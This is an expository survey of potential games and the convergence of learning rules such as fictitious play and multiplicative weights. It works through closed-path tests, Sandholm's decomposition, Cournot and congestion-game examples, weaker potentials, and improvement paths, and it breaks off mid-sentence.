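# Potential games and multilinear expected utility in the analysis of learning dynamics

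## Games, learning rules and the meanings of convergence

In a potential game, whenever one player changes strategy alone, a single function of all players' strategies changes by the amount that player gains or loses. Examples include drivers choosing routes through a congested network and firms choosing how much to produce when demand is linear. The lecture slides *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) describe the players as having the same incentives as people who share one payoff function, even though their interests may conflict a good deal. This property is especially useful in the theory of learning in games, which studies players who meet repeatedly and adjust their behaviour to past play. A potential can often be used to show whether such players reach an equilibrium, particularly in combination with the fact that expected utility is linear in each player's probabilities separately when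 players randomise independently.

### Games and equilibria

A finite game has players $1, \dots, n$. Player $i$ has a finite set of actions and a utility function $u_i$, which assigns a number to every joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. A mixed strategy $x_i$ is a probability distribution over player $i$'s actions, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one of them. A joint strategy $x$ lists one strategy per player, and $x_{-i}$ is the same list with player $i$ left out. Because the players draw their actions independently, the probability of a joint action is a product, and expected utility is a sum over joint actions weighted by those products:

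$$u_i(x) = \sum_a \Big( \prod_j x_j(a_j) \Big)\, u_i(a).$$

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that the product in the expected utility formula comes from the players drawing their actions independently, not from the game. If a single device drew the joint action, the formula would no longer hold.

A best response for player $i$ is a strategy that maximises $u_i$ while the others' strategies stay fixed. A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what the pure actions earn, so at least one pure action is always among the best responses. The best-response gap measures how much a player is leaving on the table:

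$$\text{gap}_i(x) = \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x).$$

A joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium when every player's gap is zero, and an ε-Nash equilibrium when no player's gap exceeds ε. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

Two small games will serve as examples throughout. In each cell the row player's utility comes first. In the matching game both players get 1 if they match and 0 if they do not:

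| Matching game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the column player chooses Left with probability $q$. The row player's expected payoff is then $q$ from Top and $1-q$ from Bottom, so the row player is willing to mix only if $q = 1/2$. Similarly, the column player is willing to mix only if the row player chooses Top with probability $1/2$. The game therefore has three equilibria: (Top, Left), (Bottom, Right), and a mixed equilibrium in which both players choose each action with probability $1/2$. The mixed equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of $1/2$.

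The unequal coordination game makes one way of matching better than the other:

| Unequal coordination game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here Top earns $2q$ and Bottom $1-q$, which are equal at $q = 1/3$. The equilibria are (Top, Left), (Bottom, Right), and a mixed one in which the row player chooses Top, and the column player Left, with probability 1/3 each. The better action gets the smaller probability because each player's mixture has to keep the *other* player indifferent. The mixed equilibrium gives each player 2/3, less than either pure one. To illustrate the gap, suppose both players choose by tossing fair coins. Each expects 3/4 and could get 1 by switching to Top or Left, so both gaps are 1/4. The coin tosses are therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε of at least 1/4.

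### Learning rules, and how they can fail

A learning rule determines what a player does next from the history of play. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, write it as a map from each history of joint actions to a mixed strategy for the coming round. Players see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them. Under most classical rules, players are also myopic, meaning that they seek a good payoff now and do not try to steer their opponents' later behaviour. Fudenberg and Kreps call repeated meetings with myopic players "a fairly unsavory combination", but defend it by imagining a large population in which any two people seldom meet twice and have little to gain from manipulating each other.

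Such a process need not converge. In matching pennies, each player shows Heads or Tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. At (Heads, Heads), the column player wants to switch to Tails. The row player then wants to switch to Tails as well, after which the column player prefers Heads, and then the row player prefers Heads, which returns them to (Heads, Heads). Players who take turns best-responding therefore cycle through these four joint actions forever. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses Heads with probability 1/2.

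The frequencies of players' actions can converge even when the actions themselves do not. Under fictitious play, each player best-responds to the others' past frequencies. In matching pennies, players who follow this rule keep switching between Heads and Tails, in longer and longer runs. When Garrido-Merchán ran the rule for 20,000 rounds, each player's share of Heads was 0.5025, close to the equilibrium value of 0.5. In every round, switching would have raised one player's payoff by 2.

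Game theorists once conjectured that these frequencies would always find an equilibrium. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) refuted the conjecture with a game of three actions a side:

| Shapley's game | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The unique equilibrium gives every action probability 1/3. If fictitious play starts at (Row 1, Column 1), the column player earns nothing there and eventually moves to Column 3. The row player follows to Row 3, the column player moves to Column 2, and the row player follows to Row 2. After two more moves of the same kind, the cycle of six joint actions begins again. Play stays at each joint action for a run of rounds, and the ratio of each run's length to the previous one's approaches about 1.466. Later runs therefore each make up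 about a third of all rounds played by the time they end, which is enough to keep shifting the action frequencies. These frequencies approach a hexagon around the equilibrium instead of converging to the equilibrium.

Shapley's argument covers a whole class of games with the same ordering of payoffs, so the failure does not depend on the particular numbers. It also extends beyond fictitious play. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, note that the same cycle attracts multiplicative weights, a rule that favours actions exponentially in their accumulated payoffs, and its continuous-time counterpart, the replicator dynamic. They prove that a periodic sequence of play is stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when it is stable under the continuous version of fictitious play. Missing the equilibrium need not hurt the players. On Shapley's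 cycle, in every round one player earns 1, whereas at the equilibrium the players' expected utilities add up to only 2/3.

### Four things that may converge

"The players converge to equilibrium" can mean several things, and theorems about learning differ in which of them they deliver.

- The actions played converge if, from some round on, the players repeat one joint action for ever.
- The empirical frequencies converge if, for each player separately, the share of past rounds spent on each action approaches a limit.
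- The current mixed strategies converge if the probabilities that the players are using now approach a limit. The literature calls this last-iterate convergence.
- The average joint distribution converges if the share of past rounds spent on each joint action, such as (Top, Left), approaches a limit.

The simplest meaning of convergence is that the players' actions stop changing. Fudenberg and Kreps observe that once players using fictitious play reach a strict equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone does worse, they repeat it forever. Any joint action they repeat forever is also a Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so actions in that game cannot converge under fictitious play.

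In the matching game, the frequencies of each player's actions can converge to the mixed equilibrium without the joint distribution doing so. Suppose play alternates between (Bottom, Left) and (Top, Right). Each player uses each action half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, where the expected payoff is 1/2. But the players never match, so both get 0 in every round. The joint distribution puts 1/2 on each of the two mismatched cells, while independent coin tosses would put 1/4 on each of the four cells. Fudenberg and Kreps built an example of this sort and concluded that converging frequencies are the wrong test of whether people have learned to play a mixed equilibrium. They did not believe that players would overlook such an obvious pattern.

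Fictitious play really can produce this alternation. It is enough that the row player starts out giving Right a probability of 3/4, that the column player gives Top 3/4, and that each counts this opening belief as one round's worth of evidence. The pattern is fragile, however. Sela and Herreiner (1997), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, prove that in almost every two-by-two game of this type the players almost surely end up coordinating, if they break ties at random. The unequal coordination game shows why. Players who never match must use Top exactly as often as Right, but the mixed equilibrium requires frequencies of 1/3 and 2/3. (Sela and Herreiner add that in the exceptional games the failure needs irrational beliefs or payoffs. The start at 3/4 is a counterexample.)

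Last-iterate convergence is usually the most wanted and the hardest to get. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, prefer it because it describes what the learners do from day to day. If the current strategies converge, the empirical frequencies of play converge to the same limit by the law of large numbers, and because the players draw independently, their joint distribution converges to the product of the limiting strategies. The converse is false. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights on rock-paper-scissors from a start close to equilibrium, and over 2,000 steps the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equilibrium grew from 0.036 to 1.2, even though the time average still converges. In continuous time, the replicator dynamic circles the equilibrium of matching pennies without approaching it, while the averages converge, as *Learning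 in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) explains.

Mixed equilibria pose a special difficulty for last-iterate convergence. A player at such an equilibrium is indifferent between the actions in the mixture, so payoffs alone give the player no reason to keep to the exact probabilities. Fudenberg and Kreps show that current strategies can converge to any Nash equilibrium under suitable learning rules, but admit that it is hard to see why those strategies should converge.

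Weaker guarantees about the strategies actually played are sometimes easier to prove. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) distinguishes random-iterate convergence, where the strategy from a randomly chosen round is close to equilibrium, from best-iterate convergence, where some subsequence of rounds approaches equilibrium, with no guarantee about the other rounds.

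### Points and sets

A process can also approach a set of equilibria without approaching any one of them. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, give a learning rule that brings the average joint distribution to the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions such that a player who learns only their own part of the draw has no reason to depart from it. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that, for any ε > 0, the average distribution eventually enters the ε-neighbourhood of the set and stays there, though it may keep moving within that neighbourhood.

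Convergence to the set of Nash equilibria is equivalent to every best-response gap going to zero. Whether it also implies convergence to a single equilibrium depends on the game. Both running examples have three isolated equilibria. After $t$ rounds, one more round can shift an empirical frequency by at most $1/t$, so frequencies that approach the set of equilibria in these games eventually move too little per round to jump between equilibria and must converge to one of them. Where the equilibria form a continuum, small steps do not rule out endless drift along it.

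### A quantity that only rises

The standard way to rule out cycles is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in only one direction as the process runs. Here it rises, though many authors use one that falls. If it rises strictly whenever the process is away from equilibrium, the process can never return to a state it has left, so with finitely many states it must stop. With a continuum of mixed strategies, the quantity can keep rising forever by ever smaller amounts, so one must also show that the rise per step is small only where the best-response gaps are small. Then, if the quantity can rise by at most $C$ in total, at least one of any $T$ steps raises it by no more than $C/T$, and for large $T$ the players are near equilibrium at that step. This is a best-iterate guarantee, and extending it to the last iterate takes a further argument.

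When a single learner climbs an objective, the objective is itself a Lyapunov function. Several learners with different objectives generally have no such function, as Garrido-Merchán stresses. In matching pennies, for example, the players can switch actions in a four-step cycle where each switch raises the payoff of the player who makes it by 2. Any function of their actions must return to its starting value at the end of the cycle, so it cannot rise at every switch. In a potential game, the potential serves as the Lyapunov function. Yildiz records that it rises along every improvement path, a sequence in which one player at a time switches action and gains.

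It matters that players move one at a time, because simultaneous best responses can cycle. In the matching game, the players' common utility is a potential. Suppose play starts at (Top, Right), where the potential is 0. If only the row player best-responds, the players match at (Bottom, Right), the potential rises to 1, and neither wants to move again. If both best-respond at once, they reach (Bottom, Left), where the potential is still 0, and return to (Top, Right) in the next round.

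## Exact potentials and how to recognise them

When all players have the same utility function, as in the matching game, that function is itself a potential. Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Potential Games*, extended the idea to players whose payoffs differ. An exact potential is a function Φ of the joint action such that, for every player $i$, every joint action $a$ and every alternative action $b_i$,

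$$u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a) = \Phi(b_i, a_{-i}) - \Phi(a).$$

The same Φ must satisfy the equality for every player. Weighted and ordinal potentials relax the equality, but "potential game" without qualification means a game with an exact potential.

A game's potential is unique up to a constant. Suppose Φ and Ψ are both potentials of the same game. When one player deviates, both change by that player's gain, so Φ − Ψ stays the same. The players can get from any joint action to any other by switching one at a time, so Φ − Ψ is constant.

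Every finite potential game has a pure Nash equilibrium. The game has finitely many joint actions, so Φ reaches its maximum at one of them. No player can raise Φ by deviating alone from that joint action, so no player can raise their own utility that way either. A pure equilibrium may not maximise Φ, because Φ can be higher at a joint action that is reached only if several players deviate together. In the unequal coordination game, where the common payoff is a potential, (Bottom, Right) is an equilibrium with Φ = 1, while Φ = 2 at (Top, Left).

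### Potential and welfare

In the unequal coordination game the maximiser of Φ is also the best outcome for both players. Monderer and Shapley's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that this need not be so:

| Payoffs | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1, 1 | 9, 0 |
| Cooperate | 0, 9 | 6, 6 |

| Potential Φ | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 4 | 3 |
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |

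Against a defector, switching from Cooperate to Defect raises a player's payoff from 0 to 1 and Φ from 3 to 4. Against a cooperator, the same switch raises the player's payoff from 6 to 9 and Φ from 0 to 3. Φ is highest at mutual defection, which is the only equilibrium, and lowest at mutual cooperation. The players' total payoff follows the opposite order. It is 2 at mutual defection, 9 if only one player cooperates and 12 if both do.

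To see where the welfare has gone, fix some reference action $b_i$ for player $i$ and rearrange the definition, as Milchtaich (2024), in *Potential in Population Games*, does:

$$u_i(a) = \Phi(a) + \big[u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - \Phi(b_i, a_{-i})\big].$$

Player $i$'s own action $a_i$ does not appear in the bracket, so the bracket is a function $d_i(a_{-i})$ of the other players' actions only. Each player's utility is therefore the common function Φ plus a term the player cannot influence. Conversely, if every utility has the form $\Phi + d_i$, then $d_i$ cancels from the change in player $i$'s utility when player $i$ deviates, so Φ is a potential. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* likewise describes potential games as combinations of a coordination game, where everyone gets the same payoff, and a dummy game, where no player's action affects their own payoff.

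In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, $d_i$ is 6 if the other player cooperates and −3 if the other player defects. Cooperating instead of defecting therefore gives the other player 9 points through this term, which Φ does not include. Setting $d_i$ to zero and keeping Φ gives an identical-interest game in which both players get 4 from mutual defection, the best outcome. The two games have the same incentives but rank mutual cooperation and mutual defection in opposite orders of welfare. We therefore cannot tell from Φ alone whether its peak is good for the players.

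### Closed paths

If we have a candidate for Φ, we can check it directly against the definition. Usually, though, we start with only the utilities. Monderer and Shapley's test for this case uses closed paths, which are sequences of joint actions that start and end at the same point, with one player switching actions at each step. At each step, we record the change in utility of the player who switches. The game has an exact potential if and only if these changes sum to zero around every closed path.

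If a game has an exact potential Φ, the movers' gains around any closed path sum to zero, because each gain equals the change in Φ and Φ returns to its starting value. Conversely, if the gains sum to zero around every closed path, we can set Φ to zero at some starting joint action and define it at any other joint action as the sum of the movers' gains along a path from the start. Every path gives the same sum, because going out by one path and back by another makes a closed path, around which the gains sum to zero.

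This also gives a recipe for computing Φ. Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy (2024), in *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games*, write it out for players who switch in numerical order from $z$ to $y$:

$$\Phi(y) - \Phi(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[u_i(y_1, \dots, y_i, z_{i+1}, \dots, z_n) - u_i(y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, z_i, \dots, z_n)\big].$$

The formula needs no continuity or derivatives, and computing the potential at a joint action takes only $2n$ payoff evaluations. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026), a paper on computational complexity, uses single-player deviations in this way to reconstruct the potential when the input contains only the players' payoffs. Milchtaich's integral formula amounts to averaging the sum over all the orders in which the players could switch, so it singles out no particular order.

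In a game without an exact potential, the sum of the movers' gains between two strategy profiles can depend on the order in which the players switch. In matching pennies, the gains from (Heads, Heads) to (Tails, Tails) add up to −4 if the row player switches first and +4 if the column player does.

There are infinitely many closed paths, but Monderer and Shapley showed that it is enough to check those of length four, in which two players each switch once and then switch back. Suppose the sum is zero around all of these, and take any longer closed path. Wherever two different players move in succession, reversing the order of their moves leads to the same place. The two routes together form a closed path of length four, so they have equal sums, and the swap doesn't change the total. Enough swaps put all of player 1's moves first, then all of player 2's, and so on. Player 1 now starts and ends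 at the same action while nobody else moves, so player 1's gains and losses cancel. The same is true of every other player, so the total is zero.

A small change in one payoff can make a game fail the test. Yildiz starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. If the row player defects, then the column player defects, and then each returns to cooperation in the same order, the moving player's payoff changes by +1, +1, −1 and −1, which sum to zero. If mutual defection instead pays the column player 2, the second change becomes +2, the sum is 1, and the game no longer has an exact potential. Both players still prefer to defect whatever the other does, so the direction of their incentives is the same.

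### Smooth games

When actions are numbers from an interval, such as prices or quantities, and utilities are twice continuously differentiable, a condition on derivatives replaces the closed paths. If Φ is a potential, then $\partial u_i/\partial s_i = \partial \Phi/\partial s_i$, where $s_i$ is player $i$'s action. Differentiating again with respect to $s_j$ gives a mixed second derivative of Φ, which does not depend on the order of differentiation. Hence, for every pair of players,

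$$\frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial s_i\, \partial s_j} = \frac{\partial^2 u_j}{\partial s_i\, \partial s_j}.$$

Monderer and Shapley proved that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. It is the closed-path test applied to very small rectangles, where a small increase in player $j$'s action must change player $i$'s incentive to move by as much as an equally small increase in player $i$'s action changes player $j$'s. Arefizadeh and colleagues cover the case where each action is a list of numbers, such as a firm's output of several goods, and each player's possible lists form a convex set. The condition then has to hold for every pairing of an entry in one player's list with an entry in another's.

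If the condition holds, one can recover Φ by integrating along any smooth path $x(t)$ from a fixed starting point $x(0)$ to $x(1) = s$:

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial s_i}(x(t))\, x_i'(t)\, dt.$$

The standard application is Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities $q_i$ and the price $\Pi(Q)$ depends on total output $Q$. The cross-derivative is $\Pi'(Q) + q_i \Pi''(Q)$ for firm $i$ and $\Pi'(Q) + q_j \Pi''(Q)$ for firm $j$. These agree at all quantities only if $\Pi'' = 0$. Yildiz therefore notes that the game has an exact potential only when demand is linear.

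Consider two firms with no costs and a price of $1 - Q$. Firm $i$'s marginal profit is $1 - Q - q_i$, and integrating along the straight line from zero output gives

$$\Phi(q_1, q_2) = q_1 + q_2 - q_1^2 - q_2^2 - q_1 q_2.$$

Total profit has the same terms as Φ except that the last one is $-2q_1q_2$. That term comes from the harm the firms do each other by pushing down the price, and Φ includes only half of it. As a result, Φ peaks when each firm produces 1/3, the Cournot equilibrium, where the firms together earn 2/9. They would earn 1/4 if they cut their combined output from 2/3 to 1/2.

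### Comparing whole payoff functions

Checking closed paths involves many small comparisons within a game. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, instead transforms each player's entire payoff function and compares the results.

For two players, the transformation centres each player's payoff matrix by subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding back the mean of the whole matrix. This removes everything that depends on one player's action alone. In a potential game each player's matrix is Φ plus $d_i$, and centring removes $d_i$, so the two centred matrices must be equal. Sandholm also proves the converse, that the game has a potential if the centred matrices are equal.

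In Monderer and Shapley's Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player's payoffs are 1 and 9 in the first row and 0 and 6 in the second. The row means are 5 and 3, the column means are 0.5 and 7.5, and the overall mean is 4. Centring the matrix gives −0.5 and 0.5 in the first row and 0.5 and −0.5 in the second. Centring the column player's matrix gives the same result, so the game has an exact potential. Matching pennies has no exact potential, because centring leaves both players' matrices unchanged and one is the negative of the other.

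The method also gives the potential itself, which is the shared centred matrix plus, for each player, the average payoff of their chosen action minus their overall average payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this difference is +1 for Defect and −1 for Cooperate, for both players. The resulting potential is 1.5 at mutual defection, 0.5 where only one player defects and −2.5 at mutual cooperation, which is the earlier potential of 4, 3, 3 and 0 shifted down by 2.5.

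With more players, Sandholm splits the game into one component for every subset of players, with the players in the subset active and the rest passive. Passive players count as choosing uniformly at random, whatever they actually do, and active players matter only through how far their choices depart from uniform randomisation. The components add up to the original game, which has a potential if and only if all active players in each component have identical payoffs. The potential is the sum of these shared payoffs. Takashi Ui had shown in 2000 that in every potential game each player's utility is a sum of functions, each shared by a group to which the player belongs. Sandholm's transformation adds a way to compute these functions from the payoffs.

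To decide only whether a potential exists, it is enough to look at two players at a time. For each pair of players, and each combination of actions by everyone else, one centres the two players' matrices and checks that they agree. The table compares this with the alternatives for $n$ players with $m$ actions each, following Sandholm's estimates of how the work grows:

| Method | Running time grows as | Main storage need |
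|---|---|---|
| Build a candidate Φ and check it | $n\,m^n$ | all $m^n$ values of Φ |
| Compare centred matrices pair by pair | $n^2 m^n$ | about $m^2$ numbers |
| Check every closed path of length four | $n^2 m^{n+2}$ | very little |
| Check only four-step paths between neighbouring actions | $n^2 m^n$ | very little |

The last method, from Hino (2009), is to number each player's actions and check only the paths in which two players move between consecutively numbered actions. These are enough because a path between more distant actions is a large rectangle that such small ones tile, and the changes along the interior edges cancel. For three players with ten actions each, this cuts the number of paths to check from 60,750 to 2,430. Sandholm concludes that Hino's method is better in practice than comparing centred matrices, because it needs less storage and preparation. The matrix method,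 however, shows which part of the players' payoffs has to coincide.

All of these methods take time exponential in the number of players if the payoffs are listed for every combination of actions, since the table itself is that large. A game picked at random will almost certainly have no potential. In the example with three players and ten actions each, the payoff table has 3,000 entries, and Sandholm's count implies that they must satisfy 1,701 independent equations for the game to have a potential. Potentials are therefore mostly found in games whose structure guarantees one.

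### Congestion games

The most important such structure is the congestion game of Rosenthal (1973). A congestion game has a set of resources, such as roads, and each action consists of using some of them. Each resource $r$ gives every player who uses it a payoff $c_r(k)$, which depends only on the number $k$ of players using it. A player's utility is the sum of the payoffs from the resources they use.

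Suppose three drivers each choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes times the number of drivers on it, so two drivers need 20 minutes each. Road B always takes 25 minutes. Each driver's utility is minus their travel time.

To construct the potential, imagine that the drivers on each road arrived one after another, and charge each only the travel time at the moment of arrival. With two drivers on A and one on B, the charges are 10, 20 and 25, so Φ is −55. In general, if $k_r(a)$ is the number of players who use resource $r$,

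$$\Phi(a) = \sum_r \sum_{l=1}^{k_r(a)} c_r(l).$$

Suppose a driver switches from B to A, which already has $k$ drivers. The driver's time changes from 25 minutes to $10(k+1)$. In Φ, the sum for B loses its last charge, 25, and the sum for A gains a new one, $10(k+1)$. The other charges stay the same, so Φ changes by exactly the driver's gain. Who arrived last doesn't matter, because the drivers are interchangeable.

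| Drivers on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Φ | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25 | −75 | 75 |
| 1 | 10 | 25 | −60 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | −55 | 65 |
| 3 | 30 | – | −60 | 90 |

Φ is highest with two drivers on A, and no driver then wants to switch. Total travel time is lowest with only one driver there. The second driver to take A saves 5 minutes but delays the first by 10 minutes, and Φ does not include that delay. In *Potential Function Minimizers of Combinatorial Congestion Games*, Kleer and Schäfer (2017) study how much worse congestion equilibria, including those that optimise Rosenthal's potential, can be than the optimum.

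### Every finite potential game as a congestion game

Monderer and Shapley also proved a converse to Rosenthal's result, namely that every finite potential game is isomorphic to a congestion game. That is, one can relabel each action as a set of resources without changing any payoffs. Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues (1999) gave an easier proof in *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered*, which Kukushkin (2016) also considers more transparent in *A universal construction generating potential games*. A short argument starts from the decomposition $u_i = \Phi + d_i$ and builds resources for each part.

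1. For the common part, create one resource for every joint action $a$. Player $i$ uses it when playing $a_i$. It pays Φ($a$) to each user if all $n$ players use it, and nothing otherwise. When the players choose some joint action, the only resource that all of them use is the one for that joint action, so each of them receives Φ.
2. For the part that player $i$ cannot influence, create one resource for every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions. Player $i$ always uses it, and any other player $j$ uses it when *not* playing $a_j$. It pays $d_i(a_{-i})$ to a lone user and nothing otherwise. Player $i$ is alone on it exactly when the others play $a_{-i}$, and so receives the right amount. Another player who uses it has player $i$ for company and gets nothing.

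Despite the theorem, results about roads that get slower with use do not automatically carry over to all potential games. Many of the resources in the theorem's construction give a payoff only when every player uses them, which is the opposite of congestion. The construction also needs many resources, with 6,144 for ten players with two actions each.

Kukushkin describes another universal form, which can be far more compact. In a game with structured utilities, each player has a fixed list of facilities and chooses only how to use them. All users of a facility get the same payoff from it, which may depend on what each of them does. Every exact potential game has such a representation, even if it has infinitely many actions. With two or more players, $n + 1$ facilities are enough. One facility, shared by everyone, gives each player $\Phi + \sum_j d_j$. For each player $j$, a further facility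 shared by everyone except $j$ gives each of its users $-d_j$. Player $i$'s total payoff is then $\Phi + d_i$.

Rosenthal's construction depends on the players being interchangeable. In *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, Milchtaich (1996) lets players differ in how they value the same resource at the same level of use, and finds that these games do not generally have an exact potential. They still have a pure equilibrium if each player picks a single resource and payoffs never rise with the number of users. For two drivers and two roads, the four-step test shows that an exact potential exists only if the time a driver loses from sharing road A plus the time the same driver loses from sharing road B is the same for both drivers.

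*Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games* proves that every finite game, with or without a potential, can be represented as a congestion game on a network if players may have different cost functions. The same is true if they may have different weights, as when a lorry takes up more road than a car. With equal weights and common cost functions, only exact potential games can be represented this way. Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, show that the only sets of locally bounded cost functions that guarantee an exact potential in every weighted game built from them are sets of affine functions. With an affine function, the cost of a resource is a constant plus a fixed multiple of the total weight on it.

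## Weaker potentials and improvement one player at a time

An exact potential must match the size of every gain, but a function that rises whenever a player gains is enough to show that players who keep improving must eventually stop. Monderer and Shapley therefore defined three weaker kinds of potential. In the table, $\Delta u_i$ is the change in the deviating player's utility and $\Delta\Phi$ is the change in the potential. Each condition must hold for every deviation by a single player.

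| Kind of potential | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | $\Delta u_i = \Delta\Phi$ |
| Weighted | $\Delta u_i = w_i\,\Delta\Phi$, with a fixed $w_i > 0$ for each player |
| Ordinal | $\Delta u_i > 0$ if and only if $\Delta\Phi > 0$ |
| Generalised ordinal | if $\Delta u_i > 0$, then $\Delta\Phi > 0$ |

Each condition implies the one below it, but not the one above.

If the column player in the matching game receives 2 for a match instead of 1, the game has a weighted potential but no exact one. Around the closed path from (Top, Left) through (Bottom, Left), (Bottom, Right) and (Top, Right) back to (Top, Left), the movers' payoffs change by −1, +2, −1 and +2. These changes sum to 2, not 0, so there is no exact potential. The original common payoff is still a weighted potential, with weight 1 for the row player and 2 for the column player. Dividing each player's utility by their weight $w_i$ gives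 an exact potential game with the same best responses, so weighted and exact potential games differ only in the units of utility.

Yildiz's altered Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection pays the column player 2 and the row player 1, has an ordinal potential but no weighted one. The column player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and 2 by defecting against a defector, so the column player's changes around the closed path sum to 1, which no weight can turn into zero. Both players always gain by defecting, so the number of defectors is an ordinal potential.

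For the last gap, Monderer and Shapley use this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

Only three deviations are profitable. The row player gains by moving from (Top, Left) to (Bottom, Left), the column player by then moving to (Bottom, Right), and the row player by then moving to (Top, Right). Numbering these four joint actions from 1 to 4 in that order gives a generalised ordinal potential. An ordinal potential would have to take the same value at (Top, Left) and (Top, Right), because the column player gets 0 at both. But it would also have to rise with each of the three deviations that lead from (Top, Left) to (Top, Right), so no ordinal potential exists.

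The column player's indifference is essential to this example. If no player is ever indifferent between two actions, every deviation either raises or lowers the deviator's payoff. Reversing a deviation that lowers the payoff raises it, so a generalised ordinal potential falls whenever the deviator loses and is therefore an ordinal potential.

### Why improvement stops

In a finite game with an ordinal potential Φ, players who switch actions one at a time, and only when they gain, always end at a pure equilibrium. Φ serves as a Lyapunov function because it rises at every step of such an improvement path. No joint action can therefore recur, and since there are finitely many, the path must end. It can end only where no player can gain by deviating alone.

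This proof uses only the fact that Φ rises when a player gains, so a generalised ordinal potential is enough. Kukushkin (2014), in *Cournot tatonnement and potentials*, accordingly considers this kind the most relevant to whether adaptive play converges. (Ordinal potentials are less useful once players randomise, because expected utility depends on the sizes of gains.)

Monderer and Shapley say that a game has the finite improvement property if every improvement path is finite. Conversely, every finite game with this property has a generalised ordinal potential. Milchtaich constructs one by letting Φ($a$) be the number of joint actions from which some improvement path leads to $a$, including $a$ itself. If a player gains by moving from $a$ to $b$, every joint action counted in Φ($a$) is also counted in Φ($b$). Φ($b$) also counts $b$, which Φ($a$) does not, because an improvement path from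 $b$ back to $a$ would form a cycle that could be repeated forever. Therefore Φ($b$) > Φ($a$).

1. Every joint action that leads to $a$ also leads to $b$, by one more step. So Φ($b$) is at least Φ($a$).
2. The joint action $b$ counts towards Φ($b$) but not towards Φ($a$). If an improvement path led from $b$ back to $a$, the players could go round from $a$ to $b$ and back for ever, and the game would have an infinite improvement path.

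Hence Φ($b$) is greater than Φ($a$). In the game above, the count gives the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Milchtaich's *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* uses a different function, minus the length of the longest improvement path that starts at $a$. Its values here are −3, −2, −1 and 0, and in any game with the property it is zero exactly at the pure equilibria. Neither construction helps much in finding an equilibrium, since both require tracing the improvement paths first, and these can be very long.

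Finiteness also matters. If a single player can name any whole number and receives that number as a payoff, the player can keep improving forever without repeating an action, and there is no equilibrium. Kukushkin notes that requiring closed and bounded action sets and continuous payoffs does not fully solve the problem, because some two-player games of this kind have no cycle of best responses and still no pure equilibrium.

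### When only some paths lead to equilibrium

Many games have improvement cycles and also improvement paths that end at an equilibrium. Milchtaich's congestion games with player-specific payoffs are a good example. Suppose two drivers choose among three roads, and each has a favourite road but hates sharing it:

- Driver 1 prefers Road 1 alone, then Road 2, then Road 3, then Road 1 shared.
- Driver 2 prefers Road 2 alone, then Road 1, then Road 3, then Road 2 shared.

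Suppose driver 1 starts on Road 3 and driver 2 on Road 2, written (3, 2). The drivers can then go through (2, 2), (2, 3), (1, 3), (1, 1) and (3, 1) and back to (3, 2), with the driver who moves gaining every time. But driver 1's first move was a poor choice, because going straight to Road 1 would have given both drivers their favourite road to themselves.

Milchtaich proves that best responses in these games can cycle with three drivers but not with two. In his example, driver 1 starts on Road 2 and the other two on Road 1. If the drivers best-respond in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, they return to where they started. Any other order leads to an equilibrium. For instance, if driver 2 moves first and takes the empty Road 3, nobody wants to move after that.

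A game is weakly acyclic if, from every joint action, at least one improvement path leads to a pure equilibrium. Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira (2011), in *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games*, point out that this is necessary if players who improve one at a time are to reach a pure equilibrium from every start. It is also sufficient if the next move is random enough. Milchtaich gives the argument for best responses. Suppose that each best-response move available to a dissatisfied player comes next with probability at least ε, whatever happened before, and that some path of at most $L$ such moves leads to an equilibrium from anywhere. Then the players reach an equilibrium within the next $L$ moves with probability at least $\varepsilon^L$. The probability that they have not reached one after $mL$ moves is at most

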